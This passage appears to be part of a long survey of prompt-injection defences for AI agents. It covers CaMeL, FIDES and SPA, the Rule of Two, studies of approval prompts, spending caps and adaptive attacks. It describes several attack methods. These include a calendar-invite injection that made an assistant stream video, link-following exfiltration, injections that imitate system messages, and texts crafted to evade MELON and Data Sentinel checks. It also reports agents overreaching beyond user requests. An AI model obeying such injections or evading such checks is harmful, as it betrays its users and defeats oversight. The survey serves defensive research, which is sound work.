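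These labels can become too restrictive. Because the model mixes its inputs, the software has to assume that all of them influenced each output. After one untrusted email, the rest of the run counts as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this accumulation of labels "label explosion" and lists it as an open problem. Newer systems try to trace influence more precisely. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), NeuroTaint follows untrusted data through neural and symbolic components, and Agent-Sentry checks whether such data influenced a sensitive argument.

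FIDES reduces the problem by hiding data in variables, as Willison's controller does, but only when showing the data would make the context's label more restrictive. The model can pass a hidden variable to a tool, query a quarantined model about it, or open it and work under the added restrictions.

FIDES also offers a compromise for tasks that depend on an email's content. The planning model can ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting. The answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits. An attacker can change the answer from no to yes, but he can't use it to send the planning model a new instruction. A policy may therefore let the planning model read the answer and still create a calendar entry.

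Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using injections written by someone who knew the agent's tool names. After correcting misjudged cases, they counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. The 21 injections succeeded because FIDES lets the planning model open hidden variables, and without the checks nothing restricted its actions afterwards.

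In the test that produced the zero, the researchers labeled as untrusted every data field that any of the benchmark's attacks used. The test therefore shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but not that a developer would label the right fields without knowing the attacks.

By comparison, CaMeL's planning model never sees untrusted data. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack setting even without its policy checks. But *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that most tests of injection defences use attacks that try to add actions the user didn't request. A fixed plan already excludes those actions, so these tests are weak evidence of how well it resists false values.

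### The systems of 2026

Several systems published in 2026 extend these designs to situations the originals handled badly or not at all. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) addresses agents with memory. In its example, a user asks an agent on Monday to save an invoice's details, and on Tuesday to pay it. The invoice contains a malicious instruction and an attacker's account number. An ordinary agent would load the saved text into its context on Tuesday, as ChatGPT did with the planted memories in SpAIware.

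SPA's planning model receives only a description of the saved item, such as that it is an invoice from a certain company, so the instruction in the invoice never reaches it. The model writes a complete plan, and the software checks the labels throughout the plan before any tool runs. If the policy requires a trusted account number for payments, SPA rejects the plan. If the plan passes, the interpreter retrieves the invoice during execution, with its original label still attached. In a version of AgentDojo with attacks delayed from one request to the next, 0.2% of attacks succeeded, but the checks also rejected many legitimate plans.

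Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT adds rules that cover a whole plan. CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily require an agent to close every incident ticket it opens. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a finite-state model, a map of every path the plan could take, and checks the rule on every path before any tool runs. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT sends a description of that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan.

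SPA forbids such repairs. Girrens and Wang worry that a planning model could keep revising an unsafe plan until it passed the check. In CaMeLoT, the feedback arrives before the agent has read any outside material, so it shouldn't contain an attacker's text. The planning model might still find a gap in the rules by trial and error, so the quality of the rules matters more.

Kolluri and colleagues built their system, Prudentia, on FIDES. They tell the planning model about the labels and rules so that it can avoid opening untrusted data unnecessarily. The model can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. If a colleague emails a list of ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the user misses an instruction hidden in the email, the endorsement marks that instruction as trusted too.

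*Language-Based Agent Control* relaxes the ban on tools for the reading model. A subagent can call tools freely until it reads untrusted data. After that, its label restricts which tools it can call.

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model has no access to the screen, so it must write a plan that covers whatever might appear there, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. During execution, a quarantined model processes the screen, and its output determines which branch the interpreter takes. An attacker can't add a branch but may be able to use a fake cookie notice to trigger one that helps the attack.

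In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. It also worked with GitHub on experimental support for FIDES in the coding assistant Copilot CLI.

### What the designs guarantee

CaMeL's main guarantee concerns control flow. Let $u$ be the user's request, $t$ the tool descriptions, and $d$ all the untrusted data that the agent encounters while it works. The planning model $P$ produces the plan

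$$\pi = P(u, t),$$

which does not depend on $d$. Every action the agent takes is one of the tool calls in $\pi$, and it goes ahead only if the policy allows it. The untrusted data can affect the arguments of those calls and which of the plan's branches the interpreter follows, but they can't add a call or a branch. How persuasive the attacker's text is makes no difference, so the guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

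In FIDES, the next action can depend on $d$ if the planning model opens a hidden variable. FIDES instead guarantees that every action satisfies the policy for its label. When the rule for trusted actions is in force, an agent that has read untrusted text can't take any action that rule covers.

Both guarantees rest on assumptions:

- The request really comes from the user. If she pastes in a stranger's text, the planning model treats it as hers.
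- The attacker doesn't control the tool descriptions, which the planning model reads. A system called ACE removes this assumption by planning before the model sees the installed tools, and SPA has an optional mode that does the same.
- The tools, the interpreter and the label-tracking software work correctly, and the agent has no way to act without passing through them.
- The labels and policies are right. In Microsoft's release of FIDES, data from a tool that the developer forgot to label count as trusted and public.

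The designs also rely on the planning model to turn the request into a suitable plan. CaMeL therefore relies on the model more than *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends, since that paper makes no assumptions about a model's behaviour. If the planning model misunderstood its user or had a hidden goal, it could write a harmful plan, and only the policies could block it.

The guarantees for secrets are weaker than those for actions. FIDES provides explicit secrecy. For any sequence of steps the agent might carry out, let $g$ be its effect on stored data. If two sets of data $d_1$ and $d_2$ differ only in their secret parts, then $g(d_1)$ and $g(d_2)$ also differ only in their secret parts. The agent therefore can't copy a secret into a public place.

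A secret may still affect which steps the agent takes. If the agent emails an accountant only when the user's balance is high, anyone who sees that email learns something about the balance. A stronger property, noninterference, would prevent this leak by requiring that secrets have no effect on what an outsider observes. Costa and colleagues considered it too restrictive because, in practice, it would stop an agent that had read a secret from using any tool with publicly visible effects.

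CaMeL tries to track this indirect influence, but Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a gap, which they describe in *The LLMbda Calculus*. In a simplified version of their example, a plan sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if the balance is below a threshold. CaMeL updates the variable's label only when that change occurs. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its value and its public label, so the plan can use it to decide whether to email an outsider. An attacker can't write such a plan, because the planning model works from the user's request, but one could arise by chance. Garby and colleagues also note that CaMeL has no formal proof that its tracking is sound.

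They therefore designed a small programming language for agents and proved a form of noninterference for every program written in it. The proof does not rule out information leaking through whether a program finishes. A computer checked the proof, which covers the same interpreter that calls the model. In AgentDojo's banking setting, an agent written in the language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The agent's developer still has to decide which data to label as untrusted or secret, and which tools should refuse data with those labels.

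## The case for assuming takeover and limiting the damage

CaMeL and FIDES keep an attacker's text from freely determining an agent's actions, but many agents have no such protection, and someone who assembles an assistant from ready-made tools can't easily add it. A third approach assumes that attackers will sometimes take over an agent and make it follow their instructions instead of its user's. The designer works out what an attacker could do with the agent, then removes or limits the powers that would let the attacker do too much damage.

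### Why some attacks will succeed

The fix for SQL injection relies on a distinction between commands and data that language models lack. In his post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that detecting injections, training models to resist them and marking the data are all attempts to add this distinction. He therefore expects these methods to make attacks rarer without ruling them out.

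He advises developers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to the agent's tools, and to constrain those tools with ordinary software. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already central to many websites, and it took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults. He fears a similar wave if developers build AI into most applications without planning for prompt injection. His argument is compatible with the previous approach, and he cites CaMeL as an early example of protection by design.

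Brodt, Schneier and colleagues also assume that the attacker's text will get into the system. In a February 2026 essay, they recommend interrupting the later stages of their seven-stage model, for example by preventing the text from persisting or by restricting the agent's actions. In one of their cases, an attacker put an injection in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, the injected text made Google's assistant open Zoom and stream video of the user. A rule against opening other apps while answering a calendar question would have stopped this, but defences against reconnaissance or remote control would not have, because the attack used neither. Since an attacker can skip some stages but always needs a harmful action at the end, defenders should prioritise limits on actions.

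### Two rules for combining powers

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the simpler of two widely used rules. The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can instruct an agent that has all three to send him private data. This kind of theft can't happen if any one of them is missing, however easily the model is fooled.

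Willison wrote the rule partly for users who combine tools from different suppliers, because no supplier can check every combination. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

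- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state includes deleting a file or making a purchase. An agent that needs all three properties must be supervised by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check. Otherwise it has to start a new session with an empty context, which works only if nothing carries the untrusted text into the new session. After the SpAIware attack, for example, a new ChatGPT session could look clean and still contain the attacker's text.

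### One email assistant in three configurations

Suppose a stranger's email tells the assistant to forward the user's mailbox to the sender and then delete it. The assistant can read all mail, send messages and delete them, so it breaks both rules. Meta describes three ways to restrict a similar assistant. The table shows what each would achieve if the assistant could also delete mail.

| Configuration | Harms both rules remove | Harms only the Rule of Two removes | Harms that remain |
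|---|---|---|---|
| Reads mail only from trusted senders (B and C) | Theft, deletion and fraud ordered by a stranger | None | Orders sent from a trusted person's hijacked account |
| Has no private data or sensitive systems (A and C) | Theft of private mail | None | Deletion of other mail, and fraud in the owner's name |
| Can't contact outsiders or change anything without approval (A and B) | Theft of private mail, and fraud against outsiders | Deletion | False summaries, and fraud against trusted recipients |

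The first configuration protects against the most harms, but the assistant can no longer help with mail from new people.

The second could suit a company mailbox for public enquiries that contains nothing confidential. A stranger could still make the assistant delete other customers' enquiries or send spam from the company's address. Neither action requires private data, so avoiding the trifecta doesn't prevent them. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) praised Meta's rule for covering changes of state. He later added a note there that untrusted input combined with the power to change state can be harmful even without private data.

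Meta could reply that a working mailbox counts as a sensitive system, so this configuration has all three properties. Its own example of an agent with only A and C runs in a test environment, where deletion does no real harm. But then the rule protects the mailbox only if the developer recognises it as sensitive.

The two rules differ on the third configuration. The trifecta would let the assistant delete mail freely, because deletion sends nothing out, while the Rule of Two requires approval. Willison thinks the outgoing channel is usually the easiest of the three powers to remove without making an agent much less useful.

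Finding every outgoing channel is harder. In May 2026 he described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email the user's own inbox without approval. Such an email could include an image from an outside website, and when the user opened it, the image request could leak download links to the user's files. A list of trusted recipients would not have stopped this, because the user is about as trusted as a recipient can be.

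Another leak involved a tool that Claude used to fetch web pages. Anthropic had stopped the tool from visiting addresses that the model made up, but the tool could still follow links on pages it had already fetched. A researcher built a site with a link for each letter and got Claude to follow the links to spell out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the tool's ability to follow such links.

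### When the product needs all three

These restrictions defeat the purpose of some products. A salesperson's assistant that answers strangers' enquiries using the company's private price list needs all three powers. Meta accepts that some valuable uses will fit the rule poorly, such as background tasks where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT makes a similar trade-off. It restricts outgoing network requests so that an injection can't easily send data to an attacker, but it can still distort ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's head of security, whom Willison quotes, said the mode is "not meant for everyone" and reduces what the product can do. He recommended it for people at higher risk because of who they are or the data they handle.

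An agent can sometimes have the three powers at different times. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The loss is permanent because the agent may have read an injection on the web.

David C recommends a related rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. After reading a stranger's email, the assistant could do only what the stranger was allowed to do, so it couldn't forward the mailbox. The labels in FIDES enforce a similar restriction. The rule doesn't help the salesperson, because her assistant has to use private prices in a reply to a stranger. She would need to approve the reply.

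### How well people judge approval requests

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reported a test of approval prompts with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding task, each tester saw a permission prompt whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

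Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both a person and auto mode would have stopped 943.

The company used this study to support a change to its own product, and the testers may have been careless because they had no code of their own to lose. But Anthropic also found that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they don't approve everything automatically. However, they may reject plans because they dislike them, not because the plans are dangerous.

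Even an attentive person can't judge an action if the approval request leaves out what makes it harmful. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injection makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw rows.

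They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
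| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People shown more information clearly approved fewer unsafe requests, although they also took longer and approved slightly fewer safe ones. The benefit of organising the facts around the consequence is less certain. After statistical adjustment, doing so reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. On average, half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, so they had more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one unsafe request after 50 safe ones.

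Users can also turn approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let actions go ahead automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

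Users might avoid this fatigue by deciding in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three systems with 113 people who had no software background. One asked them to approve every action, another had a model review the actions, and the third let them set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. Every participant supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested.

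The standing rules blocked these seven actions 20.1 percentage points less often than requiring approval for every action did. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and they then approved most of the excessive actions. They had approved 133 of the 148 that went through under standing rules. The simulated agent overreached without any injection, but an injected request would reach the user through the same kind of prompt unless a "never" rule blocked it first.

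Willison agrees that automated review in auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also doubts that it could recognise a malicious software package whose instructions present it as a normal step in running tests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The evidence supports asking people for approval rarely, only for consequential actions, and with a clear explanation of the effects. The software should block any action that must never happen.

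### Capping the loss

Some actions are too useful to forbid and too frequent for a person to approve each one. The owner can still limit how much they cost after a takeover. Suppose an agent can spend at most $c$ per payment and make $n$ payments a day, and an attacker controls it for $T$ days before someone stops it. The most he can take is

$$L = cnT.$$

If an agent can make at most ten payments a day of up to $50 each, and an attack is noticed within three days, the maximum loss is $1,500. That limit holds even if the model obeys every instruction the attacker gives it. Better training would make such losses rarer, while tighter caps or faster detection would make them smaller.

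A designed boundary such as CaMeL tries to prevent an attacker's text from adding a payment to the agent's plan, while a spending cap limits how much he can take if he manages to order payments. A reference monitor can enforce both, but a cap makes sense only if the owner can afford the loss it permits.

Caps work well for losses that build up over many actions. A cap on outgoing email limits how many fraudulent messages an agent can send and how many other agents a self-copying text can reach. It does little to protect a secret, because one email can contain an entire confidential file.

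OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to place each limit close to the system it protects, so that the payment service, for example, enforces the spending cap. The guide also shows why a cap isn't enough by itself. An agent that processes invoices might renew an expiring subscription from an approved supplier for a permitted amount, yet commit the company to a contract nobody had authorised. The guide lists the AI Agent Standards Initiative of NIST, the US standards institute, among the efforts to adapt existing security frameworks to agents.

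Credentials need limits too, because an attacker who steals a password or access key can use it without the agent. Willison recommends that any credentials a coding agent can see belong to accounts that are outside the live product and have strict spending limits. OpenAI recommends issuing each task short-lived credentials that work only for a particular resource and action. Longer-lived credentials should stay outside the model's context so that an injection can't make the model reveal them.

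Logging helps the owner notice an attack sooner, which reduces $T$. OpenAI recommends logging at least who started the task, which agent ran it, what the agent did and to what destination, any approvals, and the result. David C also suggests watching for failed tool calls, because attackers will probably need several tries to refine an attack. He says a log may need to include the model's full input and output, but OpenAI would keep sensitive content to a minimum because the log itself could leak private data.

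OpenAI divides the response to an incident into stopping the work, containing the affected capability, repairing the damage and learning from what happened. The owner has to be able to both stop an agent and cancel its credentials, because stopping it doesn't necessarily cancel a credential it has already passed to another service, and work already under way can continue after the credential is cancelled. If the attacker's text is still in the agent's memory or instruction files, the attack can resume when the agent restarts, so the owner has to clean those first. Deleted mail can be restored from a backup that the agent couldn't erase. A confidential letter can't be recalled once it has reached a stranger, so the owner has to protect secrets beforehand by limiting what the agent may read or where it may send what it reads.

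## Do trained defences hold against attackers who adapt and retry?

Spending caps and approval prompts matter less if attackers rarely take over the agent. Developers report that attacks now succeed far less often, but most of their figures come from tests using existing attacks or an automated attacker that the developer built. An outside attacker can study a defence, fail against it and try something new.

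### Can a model learn to separate instructions from data?

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure this. They treat a model $g$ as having two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task $s$, some data $d$ and an unrelated request $x$, called the probe. Run the model once with the probe among the data and once with the probe among the instructions. The separation score is the average difference between the two outputs:

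$$\operatorname{sep}(g) = E\big[\,D\big(g(s,\, x+d),\; g(s+x,\, d)\big)\big],$$

where $+$ joins pieces of text and $D$ measures how far apart two distributions of outputs are. A model that simply joined its two inputs together would score zero, because it would read the same text both times.

Nobody can compute that average over every possible output, so the researchers look for a telltale word instead. In one example, the model must classify a statement about a product launch as positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The model will almost certainly write "murder" if it obeys the probe, and almost certainly won't if it treats the probe as part of the statement.

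Suppose a model writes the telltale word for 160 of 200 probes when they are among the instructions. When the same probes are among the data, it still writes the word for 40 of those 160 but not for the other 120, so its separation score is $120/160$, or 75%. The score excludes the 40 probes it didn't answer even among the instructions, because otherwise a model could look secure just by not knowing an answer, such as the word for a group of crows.

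Zverev and colleagues built 9,160 such cases, and none of the models they tested scored high on separation. Microsoft's Phi-3, for example, judged the statement about the product launch and then answered the question about crows. Better prompts and fine-tuning either helped little or made the models less useful. *ASIDE* (2025), the proposal to rotate the embeddings of data, later used this score as its main measure.

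A high score wouldn't establish security, though, because it is an average over harmless probes, and an attacker wants the one text that works best. A model that ignored 99% of the probes it could answer would score 99%, and an attacker would look for texts like the 1% it didn't ignore.

Against newer models, an injection's success depends heavily on its wording. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of ready-made injection on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, using 420 AgentDojo task pairs for each kind. A blunt order to ignore the previous instructions never worked. An injection that imitated the markers between messages, so that it seemed to come from a more authoritative source, worked in 33.1% of cases. The model had become good at ignoring open commands in tool results but could still mistake who had written the text.

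They also tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI had trained on its instruction hierarchy. The five injections succeeded in 47.3% of cases on average, and even the blunt order worked in 42.9%. After He and colleagues trained the model further on a varied set of attacks, the average fell to 2.2%, and the model completed almost as many legitimate tasks as before. So models can learn to separate instructions from data much better, at least when tested with fixed attack texts.

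### Twelve published defences under attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, using attacks designed to beat them. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

All the attacks repeatedly propose texts, score them, keep the best and revise. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight candidate texts at a time. The researchers ran each one against the defended agent, and a second model graded how close it came to succeeding on a scale from 1 to 10. Later rounds built on earlier attempts, up to a limit of 800 tries. A second method used reinforcement learning to improve the attacking model over repeated attempts.

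The defences that rely on training did badly:

- StruQ, which puts instructions and data in separate fields, failed in every case the researchers tried.
- Meta SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The search attack succeeded in 96% of cases.
- Circuit Breakers trains a model to resist jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning found a jailbreak for every harmful request in the test.

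Most of the reinforcement-learning attacks on these defences imitated a system message. StruQ stops attackers from forging its reserved tokens, but they can still write ordinary text that reads like a system message.

Researchers used reinforcement learning to beat injection defences and jailbreak defences, changing mainly how they scored success. This gives some support to Anwar and colleagues' conjecture that one technique can defeat both kinds of defence. But the researchers tested each defence separately, so they didn't measure how often a single text could defeat both kinds.

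The next table covers defences that leave the model unchanged. Spotlighting puts delimiters around untrusted text, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are filters. MELON runs the agent a second time and compares the two runs. The "fixed" columns show how often a standard AgentDojo injection succeeded, and the "search" columns show the share of cases in which the search attack eventually succeeded. "Tries" is the median number of tries before the first success, excluding failed searches.

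| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed | Search | Tries | GPT-5 Mini: fixed | Search | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% | 45 |
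| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% | 110 |

A developer who tested GPT-5 Mini only with the fixed injection would have recorded no successful attacks, with or without a defence. The search attack succeeded against the same model in roughly half to four fifths of cases.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that spotlighting and sandwiching add no robustness. Their GPT-5 Mini results don't quite fit this conclusion, since the search attack's success rate fell from 75% to 47% with spotlighting. However, the researchers ran the search only once per case and say results vary a lot between runs, so part of that fall could be chance.

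### Human attackers, automated search and transfer

Nasr and colleagues also held a public contest with over 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges built on AgentDojo. Contestants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each submission. The researchers report that contestants beat every challenge.

The automated search attempted 29 of the same combinations of task, model and defence and succeeded in 69% of them, while the contestants as a group succeeded in all 29. The best contestant among those who tried them all succeeded in 75%. The comparison favours people, because dozens or hundreds of them worked on each challenge and the search had one run. Still, an automated attacker's failure doesn't show that an agent is safe from human attackers.

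Most individual submissions failed. When MELON protected GPT-5, 1.1% of submissions succeeded with the model at medium reasoning effort and 2.4% at low effort. The detailed results list a 0.0% success rate for GPT-5 on a travel task, which seems to contradict the claim that attackers beat every challenge. Successes may have been so rare that the rate rounded to zero. Scoring may also explain the discrepancy, because the contest required the agent to complete the user's task as well as the attacker's, while the headline results required only the attacker's.

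Other contests show a similar pattern. Damianakis and Psounis collected the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and to a contest at the SaTML security conference, and found that about 2% succeeded. Even at that rate, attackers can break every challenge if enough of them keep submitting.

Attacks developed on free models don't seem to work well against strong models, which limits how much effort an attacker can save by practising on them. Hofer and colleagues found that injections optimised on small open-weight models failed to transfer to GPT-5, and they cite a large public competition where attacks met similar barriers between open-source and frontier models. But they also found that an injection optimised on a set of tasks carried over to new tasks on the same model, even in other domains. The attacker therefore needs access to the target model but doesn't need to know what the user will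 ask.

In direct attacks on GPT-5, TAP succeeded about 5% of the time but had a 30% chance of at least one success in four attempts. Four attempts at 5% each can't give more than 20%, so the two figures must count attempts differently. Still, a few retries made a large difference. Stronger attacking models wrote better injections, although some safety-trained ones refused to write any.

### When more training attacks gave a weaker defence

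Developers often respond to such results by collecting more successful attacks and training on them. He et al. tested whether a larger collection makes an agent more resistant. They ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer broke 33.4% of the tasks and collected 4,282 successful injections, while PISmith broke 68.8% and collected 7,132. Against Llama-3.1-8B, RL-Hammer collected 1,671 and PISmith collected 1,783.

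The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways. In imitation training, the model learned to repeat what it had done when no injection was present. In reinforcement learning, it earned a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. Finally, they attacked the trained agents on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three methods not used in training. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful method compromised. The last column covers a third attacker, which the researchers designed themselves.

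| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but the evidence is thin. In two of the three, the difference was only one or two tasks. Even the gap between 11 and 19 tasks would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance if the two results came from independent samples. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages describe results on known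 weak spots rather than in ordinary use.

PIPETTE's collections were the largest and gave the strongest defence every time, so size itself can't be the problem. He et al. think variety makes the difference. Once PISmith or RL-Hammer finds a trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it earns more reward by reusing the trick than by looking for another. Both programs encourage variety, but they measure it by wording, which they can change without changing the trick.

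PIPETTE gives its attacker an extra reward for a successful injection that earlier tricks don't explain. A language model judges whether earlier tricks explain it, and the researchers haven't checked the model's judgements against people's. They don't claim that lack of variety is the only cause of the difference.

Imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks reduced the share of honest tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed from 40.2% to 15.5%, a drop the table does not show. Some of the model's resistance may have come from doing less. PIPETTE's full training method avoids this problem by scoring individual tokens, so the model gets feedback on where it went wrong, not only on whether it failed. Both small models completed slightly more honest tasks after this training than before it.

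He and colleagues then let two automated attackers make about 250 attempts on each of the 40 tasks. After PIPETTE's training, the number of tasks the stronger attacker broke fell from 28 to two on Qwen3.6-27B and from 37 to four on GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers report four out of 40, or 10%, as their worst result. Even if the tasks were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 24%.

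The 10% is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve, because a better attacker would probably do more damage. The stronger of the two methods was Nasr and colleagues' search attack, but a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the texts instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. This version broke only 12.5% of the tasks on an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Meta SecAlign, whereas the original search had succeeded in 96% of cases on the 70-billion-parameter version. Part of the gap may exist because small agents fail to carry out the attacker's task correctly, but the weaker attacker is also a likely reason.

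### Why a model and a filter can fail together

If a model obeys 5% of injections and a filter lets through 10%, it is tempting to multiply the two and expect 0.5% to succeed. As with injections and jailbreaks, this assumes that the two are independent, and even then it describes only a randomly chosen text. Let $m(x)$ be the chance that text $x$ takes over the model and $f(x)$ the chance that it passes the filter. An attacker who can search is interested in the best text:

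$$\max_x\; m(x)\,f(x).$$

Suppose there are 10,000 possible texts, of which 500 always take over the model and 1,000 always pass the filter. If the two properties are independent, 50 texts have both. The success rate in the test is 0.5%, but an attacker who finds any one of those 50 texts succeeds every time.

An attacker can improve a malicious text step by step by scoring each version on whether it gets past the filter and whether the agent follows it. Nasr and colleagues gave their search attack the filter's confidence score and the agent's response. Many of the resulting texts looked like routine office notes. One presented the deletion of a file as part of a company's record-keeping. A filter strict enough to block such notes would also block many legitimate ones.

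With Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding the PIGuard filter reduced the success rate of the fixed injection from 30% to zero, but reduced that of the search attack only from 100% to 71%. The filter also cut the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

Some defences rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspicious text. If the model fails, Data Sentinel treats the text as an injection. To succeed, an injection has to let the separate model repeat the word and still redirect the main model. Injections generated with reinforcement learning did both in every case, by redefining the terms of the task instead of giving the model a new one.

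MELON's second run replaces the user's request with a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, MELON treats those calls as the result of an injection. The search attack succeeded in 76% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B when the attacking model had no information about this check. When the researchers gave the attacking model a description of how MELON worked, it wrote injections that took effect only if the task wasn't a summary, and the success rate rose to 95%.

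*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also cites evidence that attacks developed separately for the model and the filter can be combined to get past both, so an attacker doesn't have to optimise against the whole system at once. Adding a filter can still be worthwhile, but its owner has to test the combined system under attack to know how much it helps.

These attacks work because every component they have to get past reads the attacker's text and responds to how it is written. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL because its plan doesn't depend on that text, so their attack would have failed in most of the chosen cases.

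### The case that hardening still pays

Advocates of training can accept all these results and still argue that it makes attacks take more effort. The search attack needed a median of 13 tries against an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Pro, 58 against GPT-5 Mini and 110 against GPT-5 Mini with MELON. Developers have since reported much lower attack success rates for newer models.

How much this protects users depends on whether an attacker can spread the cost over many targets. In an invented example, finding a working injection costs $500, the injection succeeds against half the users who receive it, and each success earns $10. Attacking one person would lose money, but sending the injection to 1,000 users of the same assistant would bring in $5,000. Such reuse seems possible, since Hofer and colleagues' injections carried over to new tasks on the same model. A developer can make it less profitable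 by detecting and blocking the injection before many users receive it.

Another argument for trained defences is that the tests give attackers unrealistic access. Nasr and colleagues' search attack used the filter's confidence score, and their contestants could see the agent's reasoning. In one version of Hofer and colleagues' attack, the attacker knows the user's exact request and file names. An attacker who emails a stranger normally has none of this information.

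Nasr and colleagues reply that security researchers traditionally assume the attacker knows how a system works, so that its safety doesn't depend on a secret. The MELON results support them, since the attack usually worked even without that knowledge. But that attacker still had up to 800 tries and saw the result of each, so although the experiment shows that hiding the design adds little protection, it doesn't show how well an attacker would do without feedback. A real attacker could get feedback from his own account, but the provider might notice hundreds of failed injections.

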